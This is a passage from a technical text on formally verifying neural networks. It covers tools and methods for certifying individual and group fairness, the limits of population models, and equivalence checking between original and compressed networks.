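**Fairness with tolerances** also covers pairs whose other attributes differ slightly, with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each of those attributes. For example, if the tolerance for age is five years, a man of 40 and a woman of 44 with otherwise identical loan applications must get the same answer. Fairness with tolerances implies attribute-only fairness, because equal attributes also satisfy the inequality.

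**Metric fairness** replaces the separate tolerances with one distance d, which measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2012 as a Lipschitz condition. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use a variant with two thresholds:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ,

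where f(x) is a predicted probability or, in regression, the prediction itself. With δ = 0, this is the strongest of the three definitions, provided that d puts every pair covered by the tolerances at most ε apart. With a positive δ, two similar people can still get different decisions if their probabilities are, say, 0.49 and 0.51.

That leeway is useful because, by the chain argument, if a network is fair with tolerances over a whole domain, age alone can never change a decision. Metric fairness with a positive δ only limits how far the score can move in each step. A confidence threshold, as in the earlier checks on the COMPAS data, also leaves room for a decision boundary.

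### Discrimination through correlated features

A developer can achieve attribute-only fairness without a verifier by deleting the protected attribute from the input. The network may still discriminate through features correlated with that attribute. Suppose 80% of applicants from one ethnic group live in the north of a town, compared with 20% of applicants from another. A network that approves everyone from the north and nobody from the south approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Ethnicity is not an input, so no pair of applicants violates attribute-only fairness. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) cites evidence of such discrimination in housing, criminal justice and education.

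Comparing approval rates across groups would reveal the problem. Metric fairness can also reveal it, but only if the metric treats applicants from the two districts as similar. Dwork and colleagues left the choice of metric to an expert on the task. Benussi and colleagues use a method that learns it from data:

1. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features.
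2. Take its weight vectors as the directions in which those features reveal the attribute.
3. Measure the distance between two people after removing these directions from the difference between them.

The distance is d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀS(x − x′)), where the matrix S removes the revealing directions. If the classifier in the example relies on district alone, two applicants with equal incomes are at distance 0 wherever they live. The network gives them probabilities of 1 and 0, so it fails for every δ below 1. If the classifier instead weights income by 0.6 and district by 0.8, the distance becomes |0.8 · (income difference) − 0.6 · (district difference)|. Two applicants are then at distance 0 if one has an income value 0.3 higher and a district value 0.4 higher than the other.

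A learned metric only partly answers the objection. A linear classifier can miss a combination of features that reveals the attribute, such as high income in one district and low income in another. The metric also partly ignores income differences if income is correlated with gender in the data, although a lender may have good reason to consider them. Correlations don't determine which differences are legitimate. People still have to choose the protected attributes, the type of metric and the values of ε and δ.

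Benussi and colleagues also use a simpler metric that ignores protected features and treats all others alike. It does nothing about correlated features.

### Bounding the change in the score

Benussi and colleagues compute an upper bound on |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs in the domain with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is a given metric. Their mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network and requires two approximations.

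The first approximation replaces the set of pairs within a learned distance ε, which is rounded, with a rotated box that contains it. With 40 features, some corners of the box can be at about six times the allowed distance, which may loosen the bound. (The complete program in the paper has ε² where its derivation gives ε.) The second encloses the sigmoid that turns the last score into a probability between piecewise-linear curves, with an error of about 10⁻⁵ for 32 grid points. Local robustness checks can ignore the sigmoid because it does not affect which class is predicted. Here the size of the change in probability matters, and the same change in the score moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 1.

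As with VHAGaR, stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound. In the main experiments, the networks had one to four hidden layers with 8 to 64 neurons each, and the solver had a three-minute time limit. The tasks were to predict income, payment defaults, credit risk and violent crime. In another test on the crime data, the method gave usable bounds after three minutes for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons, although the bounds grew with network size.

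These networks were trained without the main sensitive features. At ε = 0.25, the upper bound on the difference between similar people's predicted probabilities still exceeded 0.5 for every network. Benussi and colleagues conclude that some similar people would get different decisions, because two probabilities more than 0.5 apart fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold. But an upper bound cannot prove that any two similar people's probabilities actually differ that much. The result does show that removing the sensitive features was not enough to obtain a useful certificate.

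### Certificates for one person and for everyone

A certificate for one person fixes x and covers everyone similar to that person. For attribute-only fairness, this is trivial to check by running the network once for each value of the protected attribute and comparing the outputs. When similarity is defined by tolerances or a metric, the check resembles one for local robustness. A certificate for the whole domain lets both x and x′ vary, so it also covers unseen applicants.

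Khedr and Shoukry compared the two on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and allowed the numerical ones to differ by a small tolerance. To verify the whole domain, they joined two copies of the network and ran a complete verifier on each combination of categories.

| Tolerance | Certified around known people | Certified parts of the domain |
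|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.25% | 6.56% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 65.98% |
| 0.05 | 81.42% | 6.40% |
| 0.07 | 100% | 57.39% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 66.35% |

Fairness around known people clearly does not guarantee fairness elsewhere. The effect of the tolerance is harder to interpret. For a single network, a larger tolerance cannot increase the share that is fair, yet the shares rise and fall as the tolerance grows. Either the rows come from separately trained networks, or some checks ended without an answer.

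### Partitioning, pruning and solving

Fairify, the tool by Biswas and Rajan, checks existing networks over the whole domain. It relies on the fact that many ReLUs are always inactive when the inputs vary only a little:

1. Cut the range of each attribute into pieces and combine the pieces into partitions.
2. For each partition, compute bounds on all neurons and delete those that are always inactive, which leaves the network's decisions in this partition unchanged.
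3. Join two copies of the smaller network and give an SMT solver 100 seconds to find a violation or prove that there is none.
4. If the solver runs out of time, also delete neurons that stayed inactive on 1,000 random inputs and whose values differ clearly from those of the active ones. Then run the solver for another 100 seconds.

A proof from step 4 holds only for the pruned network, because a deleted neuron might have been active in the original network on some untested input. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the pruned network in the finished system.

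They tested attribute-only fairness on 25 networks, most of them from the data-science site Kaggle, with a time limit of 30 minutes per network. The protected attribute was age for Bank Marketing, sex for German Credit and race for Adult. The table shows the number of partitions for each dataset, summed over all its networks.

| Dataset | Networks | Neurons per network | Partitions per network | Proved fair | Violation found | Share decided |
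|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 35–318 | 510 | 1,120 | 399 | 37% |
| German Credit | 5 | 23–138 | 201 | 208 | 228 | 43% |
| Adult | 12 | 10–221 | 16,000 | 407 | 524 | 0.5% |

Only 48 of these 2,886 answers required step 4. Fairify decided every partition for three networks with 23 to 35 neurons, but none for two of the Adult networks. On Adult, it attempted only 8 to 741 of the 16,000 partitions before time ran out. It averaged 64 seconds per partition on one Adult network with 45 neurons, so covering the whole domain would take about 12 days on the same computer.

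Fairify found at least one violation in 19 of the 25 networks. With an hour per network and smaller partitions, it found violations in three more. It proved none of the 25 fair over the whole domain. Fairify still did much better than running the solver on the unpruned networks, which settled only one of them in 30 hours.

A single violation may matter little in practice. One valid counterexample is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race, but few such people exist. Users can therefore restrict the check to a target population, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. For each of two sets of such restricted requirements, Fairify found violations in 21 or 22 of the 25 networks. The results for individual partitions are more informative than the overall verdict. For one German Credit network with 24 neurons, 199 of the 201 partitions were fair,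 so a developer repairing the network can focus on the other two.

### How much of the input space is fair

Other tools report the share of the input space on which a network is fair. One of them is Libra, which Caterina Urban and colleagues presented in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019). Libra divides the input space into partitions and analyses each independently, so many processors can work at once. If it cannot prove that the network is fair on a partition, it describes the regions where the network may be biased and computes their size. Users can trade precision for speed. According to the paper, earlier work that gave definite guarantees, for other fairness criteria, had handled only networks with two hidden neurons.

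Five of the Adult networks in the Fairify experiments came from research on Libra and had 10 to 45 neurons. Fairify decided 0% to 4.63% of their partitions. Biswas and Rajan acknowledge that an extended version of Libra covered more, but they used a weaker setup and checked a different property.

*FairQuant* (2024) presents a method that reports what percentages of inputs are proved fair and proved unfair, and leaves the rest undecided. The method computes symbolic bounds from the inputs to the output. Where these are too loose, it works backwards through the network to decide how to refine the analysis. In tests on networks for four common fairness datasets, it was more precise than earlier tools and scaled better.

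These percentages describe parts of the input space, not shares of people. A partition for people in their eighties who work more than 50 hours a week may count as much as one for people in their thirties with ordinary working hours. A network could be fair on 99% of the input space and still treat many applicants unfairly if most applicants fall in the other 1%.

### Training networks to be fair

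Few ordinary networks pass these checks, so researchers have tried to build fairness into training. Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty based on an upper bound on |f(x) − f(x′)|, computed on two joined copies of the network. As they derive it, the bound covers all pairs in the domain, including pairs of dissimilar people. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards giving everyone the same score, and reaches zero only if the score is constant. The certificate comes from running the verifier after training.

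The table shows their results for attribute-only fairness. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 each for German Credit. The certified share is again the share of category combinations that were certified.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
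| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

Deleting the protected attribute would have raised all the certified shares to 100%, so the results for fairness with tolerances are more interesting. On Adult, the penalty raised the certified share from 6.4% to 100%, with an accuracy of 82.3%. But by the chain argument, this network's decisions cannot depend on any numerical feature that can change in steps smaller than the tolerance. They must depend almost entirely on categories such as occupation and marital status.

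A stronger penalty can make a network useless. On German Credit, the strongest penalty gave a certified share of 100% but an accuracy of 66.3%. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, so always predicting "good" would have been more accurate.

Benussi and colleagues use their mixed-integer program during training. For each training example, the solver looks for the similar person whose score differs most, and training reduces the difference. For an Adult network with 100 hidden neurons, this lowered the bound at ε = 0.2 to 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for a method that searches for such people by gradient steps. Training took nine hours, while ordinary training of similar networks took less than half a minute.

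Such a low bound severely restricts the network. If a numerical feature runs from 0 to 1, five steps of 0.2 cover its whole range, so changing that feature alone can move the predicted probability by at most 0.0036. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) later tested this training method on the Adult data and measured accuracies of 76.2% to 83.1%, depending on the protected attribute, compared with about 76% for always predicting the lower income class.

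Zhang and Sun propose to start with a fair network and keep it fair throughout training. The initial network has tiny random weights and gives nearly the same score to everyone. Fairify proved six such networks fair over their whole domains in 2 to 38 minutes each. During training, the method keeps a person's true protected attribute with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with another of the k possible values at random. At γ = 0 all values are equally likely, so the network cannot learn anything from the attribute. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that, on average, the updates to certain weights cancel out across the values of the attribute.

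Zhang and Sun's main theorem states that a network remains fair in expectation after one update. A later proposition states that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair, but this does not follow, because a training run consists of particular random updates, and little can be inferred about the resulting weights from the average update. Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks rather than verifying them. They changed the protected attribute of each person in the test data and found that no decision changed. This is good evidence about those people but does not prove fairness over the whole domain.

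On five of the six datasets, accuracy was within half a percentage point of that achieved by ordinary training. On COMPAS, it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on Adult took about 2% longer than usual. But the comparison omits the simplest alternative, deleting the protected attribute, which would guarantee the same property exactly. To show how hard trained networks are to verify, Zhang and Sun also cite Fairify's results on an Adult network, but they misreport them. They list as violations 15 partitions that Fairify had proved fair, and they give its average time of 178 seconds per partition as a total of 178 minutes.

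### Certificates for text classifiers

In text, many words can express a protected attribute. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, try to certify small transformers that predict income from sentences based on the Adult records. A transformer first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Chen and colleagues first train the embeddings so that gendered words such as "male" and "female" lie very close together, then keep them fixed while training the rest of the network.

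For each sentence, the method uses zonotopes to find the largest ε for which the prediction provably stays the same when every number in every word's embedding changes by up to ε. The sentence gets a certificate if ε is at least 0.0003. The words "male" and "female" each have their 50 nearest neighbours within this distance, and each is among the other's neighbours.

The certificate therefore covers only the given sentence and variants that replace its words with words whose embeddings differ by at most the proved ε in every coordinate. This includes swapping "male" and "female" or replacing several words at once. It does not cover adding, removing or reordering words, or substituting gendered words and names whose embeddings are further away.

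Chen and colleagues tested 50 sentences, which they describe as held-out data in one place and as a sample from the training set in another. The method certified 90% of them for a network with eight transformer blocks but only 12% for one with ten blocks, although both networks had an accuracy of 88%. The method is incomplete, so the lower figure may reflect either loose bounds or unfair predictions. If a sentence contains only one gendered word, running the network on both versions is enough to check the swap between "male" and "female". The proof also covers other nearby words and their combinations.

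Networks trained without gender-related terms had accuracies of 82% and 83%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. Their certificates make this explanation doubtful for the eight-block network, because exchanging "male" and "female" changes none of its certified predictions. They excluded larger pre-trained models such as BERT because verifying them was intractable.

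## Verifying group fairness over a population

Group fairness, unlike individual fairness, concerns rates of decisions across whole groups. These rates depend on who applies, as the earlier lending example with two towns showed, so a proof of group fairness needs both the network and a model of the population.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity requires two groups to have similar acceptance rates. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write it as a ratio:

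P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ,

where P(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases in which B holds. A common choice for γ is 0.8. In the town with unequal rates, the network approved 37.5% of the women and 50% of the men. The ratio is 0.75, so the network fails at this threshold. The formula protects only the disadvantaged group, but a user can add an upper limit on the ratio to protect both.

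Equalised odds compares only people with the same true outcome. Let y = 1 for applicants who would repay a loan and y = 0 for those who would not. For two groups A and B, the requirement is

|P(yes | A, y = k) − P(yes | B, y = k)| ≤ δ for k = 0 and k = 1.

Here the population model must also describe y, which is not an input to the network. This is difficult in lending because past records show whether accepted applicants repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have.

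*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler requirement that compares acceptance rates only among qualified applicants. Its population model includes qualification as an attribute of each applicant, so a verifier does not have to predict anyone's future behaviour.

### Measuring a region with boxes

A verifier can rewrite demographic parity without conditional probabilities:

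P(yes and disadvantaged) · P(advantaged) / (P(yes and advantaged) · P(disadvantaged)) ≥ γ.

Each of the four factors is the probability that a random person falls into a certain region of the input space. Computing such probabilities exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists consider harder than finding one. However, the proof requires only bounds tight enough to determine whether the inequality holds.

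Albarghouthi and colleagues built FairSquare on this idea. The user writes the population model as a short program that generates random people. FairSquare combines it with the decision program, which can be a small neural network, into one logical formula. An SMT solver then searches for boxes that lie entirely inside the region. When the population program draws its random values independently, a box's probability is the product of one probability per value. The probabilities of boxes that don't overlap add up to a lower bound on the region's probability. The same search outside the region gives an upper bound.

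For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of the region where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 is 0.5. The box where both values are positive lies inside the region and has probability 0.25, so the first lower bound is 0.25. The box where both are negative lies outside and has the same probability, so the first upper bound is 0.75. Two more boxes inside the region, each with one value above 1 and the other between −1 and 0, raise the lower bound to 0.358. Their mirror images outside the region reduce the upper bound to 0.642.

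The boxes can also serve as a certificate. As *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) explains, someone else can check that the boxes lie in the right regions and recompute their probabilities without repeating the search.

Albarghouthi and colleagues illustrate FairSquare with a hiring program that does not use an applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5. In the population model, minority applicants come from colleges ranked five places lower on average. Among applicants with ten years of experience, the program hires one from the college ranked 12th but not one from the college ranked 17th. FairSquare proved that the ratio of the minority hiring rate to the majority rate is below 0.9. When the program counted experience five times as heavily, FairSquare proved that the ratio is above 0.9.

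FairSquare determines only whether the ratio passes the threshold. The method in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) estimates the ratio itself and gave the same two verdicts. However, its integration step uses sampling and gives no statistical guarantee on the relative error.

### Branch and bound on probabilities

Solver calls take a lot of time, so Boetius, Leue and Sutter replace them with the splitting and linear bounds that ordinary verifiers use. Their tool, PV, bounds each of the four probabilities as follows:

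1. Start with one box that contains the whole input domain, and with the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Select the boxes with the highest probability and bound the network's outputs on them.
3. If every input in a box meets the condition, such as "yes and disadvantaged", add the box's probability to the lower bound. If no input does, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and repeat.

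The gap between the two bounds always equals the total probability of the undecided boxes, so PV can leave a complicated part of the decision boundary undecided if hardly anyone falls there.

After each round, PV combines the bounds. Suppose the acceptance rate is between 0.30 and 0.34 for the disadvantaged group and between 0.38 and 0.42 for the advantaged group. The ratio is then at least 0.30/0.42 = 0.714 and at most 0.34/0.38 = 0.895, so it could be above or below a threshold of 0.8. If further splitting narrows the rates to between 0.325 and 0.33 and between 0.39 and 0.40, the ratio is at least 0.325/0.40 = 0.8125. This proves the property without determining either rate exactly.

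PV can handle any population model that has a formula for the probability of a box. These include Bayesian networks, which describe how each attribute depends on a few others. A user can also add a constraint as an extra layer before the network. One such layer caps a person's years of education at their age.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound in exact arithmetic, but they do not account for rounding. PV is also complete under the mild conditions that the ratio does not equal γ and that inputs on the decision boundary have probability zero. The completeness proof does not cover the splitting rule from the main experiments, which picks the input whose split seems to improve the bounds most. It covers a variant that regularly splits the longest side of a box instead, and this variant performed about as well.

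### Problem sizes and running times

Boetius and colleagues first compared PV with FairSquare on 18 problems from the FairSquare benchmark, which combine three income classifiers, three population models and two requirements, with a threshold of 0.85. The classifiers have two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons. PV solved each problem within a minute. FairSquare solved 14 within its 15-minute limit. On these 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

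They then created a harder benchmark from about 100,000 US census records, with between one and eight attributes per person. All the attributes are discrete, so they could also run the network on every combination. With up to three attributes, this was faster than PV. There are 38,000 combinations with four attributes and 2.4 billion with eight. For networks with ten neurons, PV finished in less than 30 minutes with up to seven attributes but reached the one-hour time limit with eight.

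The number of neurons had little effect on PV's running time. With four attributes, PV took about as long on networks with 10,000 neurons as on networks with ten. Boetius and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other data, because the larger networks were no more accurate here and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

The experiments ran on a ten-year-old desktop processor without a graphics card, so newer hardware would probably shorten the running times. But the number of boxes would still grow exponentially, and many real credit models have far more than eight inputs. The loan data from the monotonicity experiments, for instance, have 28.

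### Stopping when the sample is large enough

A verifier can also draw random people from the population model, run the network on them and count the decisions. Osbert Bastani, Xin Zhang and Armando Solar-Lezama took this approach in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) with a tool called VeriFair. It keeps sampling until concentration bounds, which limit how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one, show whether the inequality holds. The user chooses Δ, the maximum probability that its answer is wrong.

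Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, shows how many samples this can take. With n samples from a group, the observed acceptance rate is within

t = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the observed rates are 0.328 and 0.395, which gives a ratio of 0.83. To prove a ratio of at least 0.8, t can be at most 0.0067. With Δ = 10⁻⁶ divided equally between the two groups, this takes about 171,000 samples per group. Reducing Δ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number only to about 275,000. A user can therefore make an error extremely unlikely at moderate cost. Bastani and colleagues chose such small values that they had essentially no effect on VeriFair's answers.

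A ratio close to the threshold takes many more samples to verify, because halving t requires four times as many. Rare groups also increase the number of draws, because VeriFair uses rejection sampling, which draws people from the whole population and discards those who do not meet the condition. If a group makes up 16% of the population, obtaining 171,000 of its members takes more than a million draws. The formula above applies to a sample size fixed in advance. A tool that repeatedly checks whether it can stop needs a somewhat wider bound that holds for all sample sizes at once.

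Sampling does not require a formula for the probability of a box, and each sample takes only one run of the network. It can therefore handle many more attributes and more complicated population models than PV can. As with statistical certificates of robustness, there is a small probability that the answer is wrong.

When a network has few inputs, proving bounds can be as fast as sampling. Boetius and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu by measuring how often "clear of conflict" gets the worst score in the region covered by requirement 1. For one network, the sampling tool ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to show with 99.9% confidence that the rate is at most 3.61%. After one minute, PV had proved that the rate is between 0.61% and 2.26%. An exact tool took almost nine hours to compute the true rate of 1.43%. But PV was both faster than ε-ProVe and gave tighter bounds on only 13 of the 36 networks.

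### When the population model is wrong

FairSquare, PV and VeriFair all depend on the population model, and a mistake in it can reverse the verdict. The population models in the FairSquare benchmark allow impossible people, such as people with a negative age. Boetius and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with every attribute restricted to a realistic range. The verdicts for the two smaller classifiers stayed the same. The table shows the results for the largest one, which has three inputs and two hidden neurons.

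| Population model | Requirement | Original model | Realistic ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | Demographic parity | Fair | Fair |
| Independent attributes | Parity among qualified people | Fair | Fair |
| Correlated attributes | Demographic parity | Fair | Unfair |
| Correlated attributes | Parity among qualified people | Fair | Unfair |
| Correlated, education limited by age | Demographic parity | Fair | Unfair |
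| Correlated, education limited by age | Parity among qualified people | Fair | Undecided after 15 minutes |

The original proofs were correct, but they were about a population that cannot exist. Including impossible people in the population model can hide unfairness. Suppose a network accepts 30% of real women and 40% of real men, a ratio of 0.75. If 20% of each group in the model are impossible people and the network accepts all of them, the acceptance rates in the model are 44% and 52%. The ratio rises to 0.85, so a sound verifier proves that the network is fair at a threshold of 0.8.

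A population model can have realistic ranges and still be inaccurate. For the census benchmark, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the records, so their proofs apply directly to the fitted model, not to the US population. An auditor with a large random sample of real applicants could instead run the neural network on the sample. With 50,000 people in each group, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that both measured acceptance rates are within 0.8 percentage points of the true ones. For a question about a real population, this estimate can be better evidence than an exact proof about a model.

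### When the population changes

A certificate can include a safety margin for differences between the model and the real population. Suppose that within each group, the probability of any event differs by at most η between the two. Each acceptance rate then also differs by at most η. If the verifier has proved a rate of at least a for the disadvantaged group and at most b for the advantaged group, the real ratio is at least

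(a − η) / (b + η).

In the worked example, a = 0.325 and b = 0.40, so the ratio stays above 0.8 only if η is below about 0.0028. A change affecting 0.3% of each group could invalidate the proof. If a were 0.39, the proof would hold for η up to almost 0.039. The proof is therefore much more sensitive to changes in the population when the network barely passes the threshold than when the two rates are nearly equal. A change in the relative sizes of the groups does not by itself affect the proof, because demographic parity compares rates within each group.

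This margin allows for the worst possible change, and η is hard to estimate when people have many attributes. If the new population is known, a verifier can do better by reusing its boxes and updating only their probabilities, because whether the network accepts everyone in a box does not depend on how common those people are. The new bounds are valid immediately but may be loose if many people have moved into undecided boxes. PV keeps only the running totals, so it would have to store its boxes to reuse them.

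### Fair to groups or fair to individuals

Group fairness and individual fairness can conflict even in a simple population. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have a high income, and everyone with a high income would repay a loan and no one else would. The table compares two networks.

| Network approves | Men approved | Women approved | Demographic parity, γ = 0.8 | Equalised odds | Attribute-only fairness |
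|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with high income and women with low income | 60% | 60% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone with high income | 60% | 40% | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The first network satisfies demographic parity exactly, but changing only a person's sex would always reverse the decision. Benussi and colleagues make the general point that a person can find a prediction unfair even if the model is fair to groups. The second network treats men and women with the same income alike, but its ratio of acceptance rates is only 0.67.

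Boetius and colleagues consider attribute-only fairness insufficient because deleting the protected attribute guarantees it. But a network that accepts everyone also trivially satisfies demographic parity.

Albarghouthi and colleagues also describe a requirement that combines the two approaches: two similar people drawn at random must get the same decision with probability above 1 − ε. A verifier can check this by joining two copies of the decision program. More common pairs count for more, so the requirement gives little protection to small groups. If 1% of similar pairs include someone over 80, a network could treat the two people in every one of those pairs differently and still pass with ε = 0.02.

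## Equivalence between a network and its compressed or updated version

Most of the proofs described so far hold for one fixed set of weights, but developers often change a network after verifying it. Pruning removes neurons or connections that seem to contribute little. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer digits, so a weight of 1.24 might become 1.2. Retraining adjusts the weights again, often to recover accuracy lost through pruning.

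Each of these steps produces a different function, so the old proof no longer applies. The two-ReLU example y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) satisfies y ≤ 0.6 for all x between −1 and 1. If the constant 0.5 changes to 0.7, the output reaches 0.7. If pruning removes the second ReLU, the output reaches 1.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so comparing their accuracy is not enough to show that they are equivalent. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, removed 21% of the weights of a digit classifier and retrained it, and its accuracy was 96.54% both before and after. The two versions could still disagree on up to 6.92% of the test images, if no image is misclassified by both.

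### Three definitions of equivalence

Let f be the original network and g its compressed or updated version. Equivalence within a tolerance ε requires ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the domain. This definition suits networks that estimate a quantity. For classifiers, top-1 equivalence requires f and g to predict the same class for every x.

Neither definition of equivalence, close scores or the same predicted class, implies the other. Scores of (2.0, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.0) differ by only 0.1 per class but give different predictions. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves every prediction the same but can change the scores by any amount.

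Top-1 equivalence rarely holds over a large domain. Compression usually shifts the decision boundary a little, and every input between its old and new positions changes class. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore proposed a third definition, which requires the two networks to predict the same class only where f has a confidence of at least δ. The confidence condition applies to f alone because the user already trusts f.

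For example, suppose f has the scores x and 0, and g has the scores x − 0.3 and 0. Their top classes differ for x between 0 and 0.3, so they are not Top-1 equivalent. At x = 0.3, the confidence of f is 0.574, so the third definition holds for any δ above that value.

All three kinds of equivalence are hard to verify in the worst case. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that equivalence within a tolerance ε is coNP-complete. Their proof converts a verification question about one network into an equivalence question about two, the original network and a version that also encodes the conditions a counterexample must meet. The outputs of the two networks differ by ε or more for some input exactly when a counterexample exists. The 2024 paper proved that Top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete and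 that the confidence-based version is at least as hard.

### How a difference passes through a layer

The difference variables used earlier for one network with two inputs also work for two networks with one input, but the rule for weighted sums changes. Let v be the values that enter a layer of f, and v + d the values that enter the same layer of g. The layer has weights W and biases b in f, and W′ and b′ in g. The gap after the weighted sum is

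W′(v + d) + b′ − (Wv + b) = W′d + (W′ − W)v + (b′ − b).

The first term carries the existing gap forward. The second is the new gap that the changed weights create. It grows with the original values v, so a verifier has to bound v as well as the gap. Both networks receive the same input, so d is 0 at the start.

For x between 0 and 10, bounding ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.98x) separately puts the first between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 9.8, which allows a gap of 10. By the rule, the gap before the ReLU is (0.98 − 1)x = −0.02x, which is at most 0.2 in size. The ReLU cannot enlarge it, so the final bound is also 0.2. This bound is exact because the gap reaches 0.2 at x = 10.

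Keeping the gap as an expression in x for as long as possible also gives a tighter bound. Suppose the next layer multiplies by 0.5 in f and by 0.51 in g. Intervals alone bound the gap between −0.102 and 0.1. If we keep the expressions, the gap is 0.51 · (−0.02x) + 0.01x = −0.0002x, which is at most 0.002 in size.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Ordinary verifiers can compare two networks, f and g, if a user joins them into one network that computes g(x) − f(x). *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) tested this approach by joining a network to an identical copy, so that the correct difference was always 0. DeepPoly and ReluVal, two of the leading verifiers of the time, both failed to prove this. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and more time would not have helped DeepPoly, which is incomplete. Whenever either verifier had to approximate a ReLU, it lost the relationship between the two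 copies' values.

Paulsen and colleagues' own tool, ReluDiff, passed the test in less than a second by pairing the neurons of the two networks and directly bounding the difference within each pair. When ReluDiff has to split an input range, it chooses the input by comparing the gradients of the two networks, because an input that affects both outputs equally contributes little to their difference. Of 842 properties tested on networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

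ReluDiff's main weakness is its treatment of unstable ReLUs. It often replaces the expression for the gap with two constants, so the analysis of later layers can no longer use the fact that the gap was, say, −0.02x. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) uses sloped bounds that preserve part of the expression. It also gives some uncertain gaps their own variables, so if one later neuron adds such a gap and another subtracts it, the uncertainty can cancel instead of counting twice. Doing this for every unstable ReLU would take more computation and could reduce the benefit, so NeuroDiff selects the neurons by heuristics.

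The table shows the effect on a small network with two inputs between −2 and 2, whose weights are rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds for each network | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds and one new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On a set of 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

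Both tools need to match each neuron in f with one in g, so they cannot compare networks of different designs. They can still compare a network with its pruned version, because a removed connection is the same as a weight of 0, and a removed neuron is the same as one whose incoming weights are all 0.

### Networks with different structures

MILPEquiv, a tool that Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz presented in 2020, encodes both networks and the equivalence property in one mixed-integer linear program, which doesn't require the networks to have matching neurons. It can also compute the largest radius around a data point within which the two networks remain equivalent. But it worked only on small problems, such as two classifiers for 64-pixel digits with 84 ReLUs in total.

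The 2021 paper by Teuber and colleagues uses geometric path enumeration instead, which follows whole sets of inputs through the networks. It represents the sets as star sets, described earlier, and works as follows:

1. Send the input set through f. Wherever a ReLU is unstable, split the set in two and record the condition that separates the parts.
2. When a part reaches the output of f, go back to the inputs that belong to it.
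3. Send these inputs through g and split them further where necessary.
4. On each final part, both networks are linear functions of the same variables. Subtract one from the other and find the largest difference with a linear program.

Step 2 ensures that the method compares the outputs of f and g for the same input. The method outperformed MILPEquiv on four of five benchmarks for equivalence within a tolerance, and it was better at finding counterexamples.

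The method is less suitable for nearly identical networks. If a ReLU switches on at x = 0.5 in f and at x = 0.501 in g, the enumeration must split at both points and examine the thin slice between them. This adds cases, and linear programming solvers become numerically unreliable on such small sets. Teuber and colleagues therefore use exact fractions to confirm that a part is empty before discarding it. They recommend ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for comparing a network with a copy that stores the same weights with fewer digits.

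### Which properties gain from tracking differences

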